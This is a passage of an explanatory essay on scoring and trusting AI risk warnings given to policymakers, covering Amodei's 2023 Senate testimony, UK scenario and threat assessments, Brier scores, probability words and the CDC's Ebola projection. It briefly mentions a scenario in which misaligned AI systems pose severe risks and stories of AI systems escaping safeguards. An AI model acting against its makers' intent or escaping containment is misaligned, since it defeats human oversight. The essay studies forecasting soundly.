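# How reliable are alarm-style AI risk scenarios written for policymakers?

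## What an alarm-style scenario is and how a warning is scored

An alarm-style scenario is a story of how events could unfold that depicts serious harm and is meant to move readers to act. Since 2023, company heads, civil servants, think tanks and legislators' staff have sent governments many such warnings about artificial intelligence. Most give a date, and some give a figure for the jobs or money at stake. Some of those dates have now passed, so the warnings can be checked against events, though how often they were right depends heavily on what "right" means.

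For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 about the use of AI to cause harm with biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he wrote that AI systems could already fill in some of the specialist steps towards causing such harm, but "incompletely and unreliably". He added that a straightforward extrapolation suggested "a substantial risk" that AI systems would supply every missing piece within two to three years, unless suitable guardrails were in place.

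The three years ran out in July 2026, and there is some evidence that Amodei was right. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British officials, AI systems crossed critical thresholds for the risk of severe misuse in 2025. Tests behind the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, showed AI systems rivalling or surpassing human experts in a growing number of domains. But the claim about thresholds rests on a press release from Anthropic, the company that gave the warning, and rivalling experts falls short of filling in every missing piece. Nobody in 2023 named a test that would settle the matter. The condition about guardrails makes the warning even harder to score. Anthropic had already added safeguards to its own system before the hearing, and a defender of the warning can always reply that safeguards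 prevented anything worse.

The warning also changed between the written testimony, the hearing and the press. The spoken version, as it appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, omits the written version's condition. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a story in an Indianapolis business newspaper, reported that Amodei feared AI could be used this way "in as little as two years". A newspaper reader checking the warning later might well look for an actual weapon, whereas the written testimony concerned what AI systems would be capable of without safeguards.

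### The documents that reach policymakers

Besides hearing testimony, policymakers read narrative scenarios, of which AI 2027, an American story of runaway AI progress, is probably the best known. British scenarios show how writers can leave probability out from the start. For the original set, in 2023, staff at the Government Office for Science picked five critical uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030. They removed the incoherent combinations, which cut the total from 32 to 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. An improbable scenario could therefore make the final set because it differed from the others.

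The 2026 update includes a "Take-Off" story in which misaligned AI systems (systems that do not act as their makers intend) pose severe risks. The Government Office for Science calls the stories "not predictions" and says that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. It also assumes no policy response from the UK government, so that officials can test policies against each story. If ministers act and 2030 turns out well, nobody could fairly mark the grimmest story wrong. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios with ten endings from the European think tank CFG, likewise describes its scenarios as "plausible".

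*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes the long-standing disagreement behind this. Scenario planners hold that there are so many possible futures that people can speak only of plausibility, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. In practice the two approaches get mixed. The Government Office for Science, for example, presents scenarios that are not forecasts, but its key findings, a few pages away, include the forecast that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

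An official threat assessment, by contrast, is meant to estimate likelihood. Government analysts attach a word for probability to all, or at least most, of their judgements about a danger. British examples include the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. In a newer assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged in May 2025 that it was "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks by 2027. It saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by then.

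Researchers who run expert surveys ask for numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a monthly survey of more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts' median answer was 20.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Such a number is easy to check later if readers know what question the respondents were answering. The institute had to revise its *Introducing LEAP* after readers spotted an error involving a question with a "metaprediction" framing, in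 which respondents guess other people's judgements.

The best-known claim in the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. The staff, who work for the Democrats on the Senate's health, education and labour committee, produced the figure by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could take over. The results are exact counts, such as 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, or 89% of that workforce. The report gives no probability, so a reader can't learn from these counts how likely the losses are. The staff wrote that no one knows exactly what will happen and called the figure "one potential future", in which corporations push ahead aggressively.

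### Turning a warning into a score

A forecast resolves when people know the outcome and can mark it yes or no. The rules for marking it can affect a forecaster's estimate more than the subject does. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, put the chance of an AI-assisted Millennium Prize solution by 2027 at 2% because of how the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prizes. The institute counts a problem as solved only when at least two years have passed since publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025.

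Once a forecast has resolved, the usual measure is the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it for a single forecast as

b = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that then fails to happen scores 0.9², or 0.81. At 60% the same failure costs only 0.36. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. A person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, which makes a natural baseline. On ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill, superforecasters had a score of 0.086. A person would get about the same by saying 71% before every event that happened and 29% before every one that did not.

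Squaring the gap discourages exaggeration. If a writer believes a disaster has probability p and announces f, the writer should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The writer controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. Someone who believes 60% but announces 90% to get attention should therefore expect a worse score, 0.33 instead of 0.24. If the score were the unsquared gap, the same person would do best by announcing 100%.

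None of this works on the word "could". A claim that something could happen fits every probability above zero, and therefore both outcomes, and there is no f to put into the formula. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) advised the White House that "powerful AI", meaning among other things systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website Anthropic summarised the same submission with the words "we expect", and gave late 2026 or early 2027. If 2027 ends without such systems, the sentence on the website will have failed and the one in the submission will be untouched. (Elsewhere in the submission the company stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which anyone can mark in January 2029.)

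Amodei's "substantial risk" is only a little better than "could", because whether the warning looks good or bad depends on how the phrase is read. One reader might take it as 10% and another as 60%. Those readings would score 0.01 and 0.36 if the event did not happen, and 0.81 and 0.16 if it did.

A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster, since someone who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten. A longer record can show both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If 20 of 100 warnings come true, an analyst who gives every warning 20% has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.16. A more skilful analyst gives 80% to twenty of the warnings, of which 16 come true, and 5%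 to the other eighty, of which 4 do. This analyst is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.07. An alarmist might sort the warnings into the same two groups but give 100% to the smaller group and 50% to the larger one. The alarmist discriminates as well as the skilful analyst but scores 0.24, worse than the analyst who could not tell the warnings apart. The alarmist's ranking would still help in deciding which dangers to address first, but the probabilities would be a poor guide to how much to spend on them.

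Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard ways of splitting the Brier score into components suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to forecasts with mixed topics and time spans. Warnings about AI range from cyber attacks to unemployment, so any calibration figure for them as a group deserves some caution.

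### Words for probability and words for confidence

British intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in words rather than numbers. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post in the Cabinet Office, sets their standards. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows. To keep the meaning of each term consistent, PHIA maintains a probability yardstick, a table that ties each term to a range. The last two columns below add the Brier score for the midpoint of each range.

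| Term | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the probability at 52% has to round. "Realistic possibility" is the safest term for an analyst to use, because the score will be nearly the same whether or not the event happens. A layperson may also misread it as "we cannot rule it out", when the analyst means a nearly even chance.

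In its wider rules for analysts, PHIA (2025) asks that judgements be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, which is nearly the definition of a forecast. A judgement with all three can still be hard to score. In the 2025 cyber assessment, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lagged or stayed as they were. This judgement includes a probability and a date, but it depends on a condition and gives no measure of "more vulnerable", so two honest scorers could disagree about whether it came true.

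A confidence label describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is. PHIA has three ratings, high, moderate and low, and analysts choose among them by considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also put the chance of a coup in a country with no reliable reporting at 50%, but with low confidence, because next week's news could change the estimate a lot. "Likely, with low confidence" therefore expresses the same probability as "likely, with high confidence", but the estimate is more likely to change with new information.

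Even professionals struggle to distinguish a probability from the confidence in it. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found the distinction unclear in American practice, since the factors that matter for a probability matter equally for the confidence in it. US agencies also define and use confidence levels differently, which confuses both analysts and their readers.

### Being right and being believed

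A warning's accuracy depends on outcomes. A warning is vindicated when an audience later judges that it was right, often from memory and usually without looking up the resolution rules. That judgment can be wrong for both accurate and inaccurate warnings.

- Accurate and vindicated: British Defence Intelligence tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, as a UK government news story recalls.
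- Inaccurate and discredited: British intelligence wrongly credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war, and the Butler Review into that failure led to the creation of PHIA's post in 2005, according to Powerbase's *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis*.
- Accurate but discredited: Mayland's 2% for a Millennium Prize solution by 2027 is on course to score almost perfectly and to look absurd.
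- Inaccurate but vindicated: some pundits with poor forecasting records keep large audiences that go on treating them as proved right.

Mayland's forecast looks absurd because, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis is on the Clay list (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). But under the two-year rule, the institute cannot count it as solved before late 2028, so the question for 2027 will resolve as "no".

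The evidence about pundits comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts over some twenty years. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* recounts that most did only slightly better than chance, and that those with the biggest media presence were the least accurate. Tetlock suggests this is because the media need a story and often prefer people with unusual or controversial views to people with good records. A minister who chooses advisers by their prominence may therefore get less accurate ones.

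## Why a sound warning can still fail to come true

A warning can fail because the people who gave it were wrong, but it can also fail when their reasoning was good. Anyone defending a failed warning will want to show that the reasoning was good, and can use four arguments to do so. Each argument is sound up to a point, but each can also be used to excuse warnings that don't deserve it.

### Every added detail lowers the probability

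Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Each step would need a chance of about 92% for the whole scenario to be more likely than not. A reader who finds every step convincing will probably find the scenario convincing too. In experiments, people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed version of it, even though adding detail can't make a story more probable.

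Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by ignoring how each step's probability depends on the earlier steps. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each seems to have a 50% chance when considered alone but has an 80% chance once the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the 50% figures gives 0.4%, which is more than forty times lower than the correct figure of about 17%.

A defender of the scenario can reply that 17% is the chance of this exact story, and that the world could reach the same disaster by another route. A scenario can also get some details wrong and still be right in its main direction. If its eight claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all eight coming true would still be 17%, but the chance of at least six would be about 80%. It makes sense to score the claims separately, because marking the whole scenario as a failure over one wrong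 claim would ignore what it got right.

Someone defending a scenario can wait for the results and then decide which claims were the main ones, so a fair scorer has to list them beforehand. Timing also matters more in some decisions than in others. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to treat specific years as tentative and prepare for a range of outcomes, because the researchers trust the general movement towards earlier dates more than any single date. That advice is reasonable for an official building up a team of technical experts, but less helpful to one who must decide whether to spend the money this year or in ten years.

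### Cheap precautions justify improbable warnings

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when an improbable danger deserves a response. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss that it would avoid, and p the probability of the danger. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when C is less than pL, or

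p > C / L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Such a precaution is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 10%.

If a precaution costs 1 and the avoidable loss is 50, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 2%. Suppose someone gives a hundred separate warnings, each at 5%. Heeding them all costs 100, while ignoring them all costs 250 on average and could cost much more, because the standard deviation is about 109. Stephenson (2025) derives general formulas for both the average loss and its variance. About 95 of the hundred warnings will be false alarms, but all of them were right to give because 5% is above the 2% threshold.

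In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), the villagers run out, see no wolf, and conclude that the boy is an alarmist whose probabilities are wrong. Their evidence is very weak, because even when the 5% estimate is right, ten warnings in a row will all be false alarms about 60% of the time.

None of this defends a boy who put the chance of a wolf at 80%. If he were right, ten false alarms in a row would have a probability of about one in ten million, so the villagers would be right to stop trusting his numbers. Even at the true figure of 5%, they should still have come running if the cost was 1 and the potential loss was 50. But the exaggeration does harm when precautions cost more. A village that believes the 80% figure should be willing to pay up to 40 for protection that is worth only 2.5.

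The rule also requires L to be the loss that the precaution would avoid. If the precaution prevents only a fifth of the damage, L falls from 50 to 10, the threshold rises to 10%, and a warning with a 5% chance of coming true no longer justifies the expense. AI scenarios often describe the whole catastrophe and then recommend a measure that would prevent an unknown part of it.

A large enough potential loss can justify almost any precaution. If the loss is a million times the cost of the precaution, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event exceeds one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that finely. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI (artificial general intelligence) because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. They define AGI as AI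 that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that the harm from precaution is easy to underestimate. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued.

The basic rule assumes that people act on every warning, but false alarms can make them less likely to do so. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) let the share who comply depend on the false alarm rate. If a share q complies, a warning leads to an average cost of qC + (1 − q)pL. In the example above, that is 1 if everyone complies but 2.2 if only one person in five does. The best threshold for warning then depends on how people react as well as on C and L. A warner who wants people to heed warnings about dangers with a 50% probability may have to keep quiet about some with a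 5% probability, even though a perfectly rational audience would want to hear about them.

### Warnings that change what they predict

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to about 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015. The final count for the whole epidemic was 28,610. The CDC might have been badly wrong, or its warning might have prompted the action that prevented the cases. The details of the projection help distinguish between these explanations.

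*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, assuming no further intervention and no change in behaviour. Its spreadsheet model tracked people day by day as they went from susceptible to infected, infectious and recovered. It divided patients into those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home or in the community with some protection against infecting others, and those at home with none. The modellers adjusted the size of each group, its risk of spreading the disease and the number of imported cases until the results matched the cases reported up to late August, then ran the model forward to produce the projection.

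The larger figure came from multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. The modellers got this factor by comparing the number of beds their model implied were in use with experts' opinions of how many were. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) gave lower factors of 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone. Applying these to the cases reported by then gives very roughly 34,000, still far below 1.4 million, so the correction explains little of the gap between the projection and the outcome.

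The table leaves out the correction so that its figures can be compared like for like. The reported figures for late September come from the *Epidemiological update* (2014) by ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, and those for January come from the World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015).

| Date of projection | Country | Projected cases | Reported cases | Projected ÷ reported |
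|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Liberia | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| 13 September | Sierra Leone | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.9 |
| 30 September | Both | about 8,000 | 6,000 (28 September) | 1.3 |
| 20 January | Both | about 550,000 | 19,140 (25 January) | 29 |

The model was accurate for two weeks. By the end of September its total was about a third too high, and all of the excess was in Liberia, where it projected about 6,000 cases and only 3,696 were reported. New aid had hardly had time to work by then, which suggests the model was simply wrong, although the World Health Organization warned that several important places were under-reporting. The error then compounded. Starting from 6,000 cases, Liberia would have about 500,000 by 20 January if cases doubled every 17.5 days, the middle of CDC's range for the country, but about 130,000 if they doubled every 25 days.

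There is better evidence that the forecasts were wrong about how Ebola spread. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, found that growth within districts was mostly slower than exponential, even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola passes through close contact, often within a family, so a local outbreak soon slows as fewer relatives are left to infect and neighbours become careful. National totals hid this pattern, and the district data became public only in November 2014.

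The warning defeated itself only if it prompted action and that action came in time. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably prompted the strong international response. CDC's modellers agree. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review of their own work, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that CDC's leaders and US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projection, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. But some of the response came before the projection was published. President Obama had already pledged $763 million and 3,000 troops, according to International Business Times' news story about the projection, *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014). The model could have influenced that pledge only if officials in the government had seen its results before publication, and they were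 using such estimates by early September.

Much of the American aid arrived too late to explain why the forecast did not come true. Eleven treatment units that the US military built in Liberia treated 28 patients in total, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Stars and Stripes (2015), and cases had fallen drastically before the first unit opened. In early November, Michigan Public (2014) carried a report that many existing Ebola hospitals in Liberia had empty beds. Other measures took effect sooner. CDC estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. The eventual number prevented was probably larger, because those people would have infected others. But the estimate relies on a model of what would have happened without these measures, which is what is in dispute.

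People also changed their behaviour because they could see the epidemic around them. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* (2015) tested this for one Liberian county. When the modellers added the extra treatment beds but left behaviour unchanged, half of their simulations produced at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, more than all of Liberia had reported by late January. The model fitted well when they let awareness of the disease grow gradually. If a villager stopped touching the dead after seeing neighbours die, that change helped make CDC's projection wrong, but CDC's warning did not cause it.

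Most of the miss therefore seems to come from errors about how Ebola spreads and how people respond to it. The warning probably also helped prevent the outcome it described, but nobody knows how much. CDC qualified its projection more than the headline figure alone suggests. Meltzer and colleagues listed spontaneous changes in behaviour among the limitations, and suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate than longer ones. January was nearly five months after their last data. They also wrote that the higher projections would "become very unlikely" with rapid and sustained action. The projection of 1.4 million cases was conditional, and the condition failed, as was always likely.

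Some of the paper's other claims are easier to check. In the model, the epidemic declined once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that reduced transmission. According to an assessment that Meltzer and colleagues quote in their review, transmission did fall rapidly in both countries after this tipping point. They complain that people unfamiliar with modelling may dismiss a whole model because of one disputed assumption. They have an interest in saying so, but their point is a good reason to score the claims about 70% and 1.4 million separately.

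It is easier to check whether a warning prevented the outcome it predicted when the warner gives two forecasts, one assuming nobody acts and one assuming people do. CDC partly did this, projecting a peak of 1,335 new cases a day if a build-up of treatment beds began in late September and 4,178 if the same build-up began a month later. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for AI, mainly because officials want to know what difference their decisions would make. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate included no such pair of forecasts.

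AI forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but the industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

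Moore's Law shows that a forecast can become a target, but the RAND report does not measure how far this has happened with AI. It's also unclear whether an alarm makes its own prediction more or less likely to come true. A warning that dangerous AI could arrive within three years may persuade investors to fund its development and legislators to restrict it. The warning could then help bring about the AI by the predicted date and also help prevent the harm. It would count as a false alarm if judged only by the harm, but as a success if judged only by the date.

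### The warnings people remember

People remember warnings that were spectacularly right or wrong, such as British intelligence on Ukraine in 2022 and on Iraq in 2003, and the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases. A list of such cases can't show how often warnings come true, because nobody knows how many other warnings have been forgotten.

Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings and 200 come true, a hit rate of 20%. If people remember 30 of the successes and 10 of the failures, the rate appears to be 75%. If they remember 5 successes and 45 failures, it appears to be 10%. An advocate and a sceptic can therefore both compile honest lists of real cases and reach opposite conclusions. Warnings that prompt people to prevent a disaster are probably especially likely to be remembered as false alarms, because the disaster never happened.

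Chretien and colleagues, in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (2015), searched for every published modelling study of the epidemic and found 66. Twenty-two models forecast case numbers on the assumption that the response would not change, and 18 of them forecast too many cases. CDC's projection was therefore an extreme case of a common error. The average percentage error grew by 29% for each additional week ahead that a model forecast. It was 90% lower for models that restrained growth in some way, for example by letting transmission decay over time.

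Even this count has gaps, because some modellers who worked directly with the response never published their results. It also cannot separate forecasts that were simply wrong from those that prompted action that prevented the outcome, since a successful response would make all 22 forecasts look too high. A famous, well-documented failure can show how a warning goes wrong, but a hit rate requires a list chosen without regard to the outcomes, such as every judgement in a series of official assessments. Such lists are rare for AI. Sarma and colleagues note that most past predictions about when advanced AI would arrive were informal and had vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically.

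## What experiments show about vivid scenarios, confidence labels and lost trust

A policymaker who reads a warning has to judge how likely the predicted event is and, once the predicted date has passed, how far to trust the people who gave the warning. Psychologists have studied both judgements since the 1970s, mostly with students and online volunteers but occasionally with professional forecasters and security officials. In these experiments, a good story often led people to overestimate the probability of an outcome. Once the outcome was known, people's trust depended more on whether the advice had turned out well than on how accurate the stated probability was.

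### Why a detailed story seems more probable

In a study published in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

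A threefold difference can change a decision even when both probabilities are tiny. Going by their average estimate, the forecasters who read about Poland should have been willing to pay $1 to avoid a $400 loss from the event, while the other forecasters should not. The effect was smaller in other examples. Forecasters gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a sample of 245 Canadian students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

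Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The higher figure may partly reflect that the mention of Poland reminded people of a route to the break that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower figure was the mistaken one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also make the error when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates whether a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58% of them. In another group, the part about age concerned a different man, and only 29% made the mistake. The longer statement no longer told a story, because one man's age doesn't help explain another man's heart attack.

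Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In one experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. Among other students, who were given the finding that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. AI scenarios depend heavily on motives, such as the fear of a rival that leads a government to rush a dangerous system into use. The motive makes the story easier to believe, but it is also one more claim that has to be true.

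Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to happen together, they start from an easier question, which is how likely the effect is if the cause happens. That probability is often high, and it raises their estimate for the two together. Explanation can help. When 88 Stanford students saw the correct reasoning about a bet on dice beside a tempting wrong argument, 76% chose the correct one. The same kind of explanation worked much less well for a question about Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. An AI scenario is more like the Linda question than the dice bet, so a footnote about compound probabilities may not help its readers much.

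Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when nothing has changed its chances. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Imagining can also affect behaviour. Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later given the chance. Officials who role-play an AI disaster may likewise become more willing to pay for precautions, even if they have learned nothing about how likely one is.

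### The case for scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants estimated the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada or Japan, worked through detailed scenarios leading to each, and then estimated the probabilities again. Only one of the futures could happen, but after the exercise the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, apparently because they found something plausible in every scenario.

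Suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. The expert then considers four separate routes to a break-up and gives each 10%, which seems modest. The chance of a break-up is now 40%, and the total is 120%. Scaling everything back to 100% still leaves the chance of a break-up at 33%. The outcome with the most stories gains probability at the expense of the others. A set of AI scenarios with four disasters and one good ending could therefore make readers more pessimistic even if its writers never mention probability.

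The same process can also correct a mistake. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. People given a full list of causes put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group got the list without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but put only 14%. People gave little thought to causes that were not on the list, and even experienced mechanics underestimated what was missing. A minister who has never considered how AI could cause serious harm may also underestimate the risk, and a scenario that raises the minister's estimate could make it more accurate.

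Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), argued that planners can use one bias to counter another. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, but a vivid story about an unexpected future makes that future seem more probable, which can bring them closer to a sensible level of doubt. In Schoemaker's experiments, people who worked through scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This argument works best for a set of contrasting scenarios, because a single alarming one may just make readers overconfident about a different future.

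Tversky and Kahneman also saw uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Such estimates can also make a danger look too small. People overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance that it will fail, because it can fail in many ways that each look improbable. A convincing story about safeguards containing an AI system therefore deserves as much suspicion as one about the system escaping.

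### What readers make of "unlikely" and "low confidence"

Official assessments avoid some of these problems by stating a probability, but readers often misunderstand the words used to express it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, ties its terms to ranges much as British intelligence does. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when each sentence gave the numbers beside the word. Budescu and colleagues later found the same benefit in samples from 24 countries, where giving the numbers in the sentence worked better than letting readers consult a table.

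Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found an even larger distortion among American and Canadian volunteers. On average, readers took "likely" to mean 63%, which fits the British yardstick's range of 55–75%. But they took "unlikely" to mean 48%, only 15 points lower and well above the yardstick's range of 25–35%. Such a reader could take the NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 to mean a nearly 50% chance. If no such attack came, a forecast of 30%, the midpoint of the yardstick's range, would have a Brier score of 0.09, while the reader's 48% would score about 0.23.

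Individual answers vary widely around that average, and another method gives a very different result. Researchers show people a chart of how far floodwater has travelled in the past, then ask them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports that people tend to pick a distance beyond anything in the chart, as if "unlikely" meant 0%. *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* reports the same preference for values at the high end. Adding a number after the word does not remove this preference, but putting the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", nearly does. One reader may therefore take an official "unlikely" to mean a 50% chance, while another takes it to mean the event won't happen.

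In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments in either words or numbers. Those who got numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is some evidence against the fear that precise figures make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters.

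Confidence labels cause a different problem, because "low confidence" can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), separate the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information would change the estimate. In their experiment, each of these affected national security professionals' views of a decision in its own way, as it should. A minister told only "low confidence" has to guess which is meant. There is a good case for waiting a month if next month's tests of an AI system could change the estimate a great deal, but waiting achieves little if the estimate is uncertain because experts have disagreed for years and no decisive evidence is coming.

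### Trust after the outcome

Jenkins and colleagues tested how much credibility experts lose when something they called unlikely happens. They told 291 online volunteers about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance of lava travelling 3.5 km as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, then rated both again. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. The loss was also significantly larger with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone.

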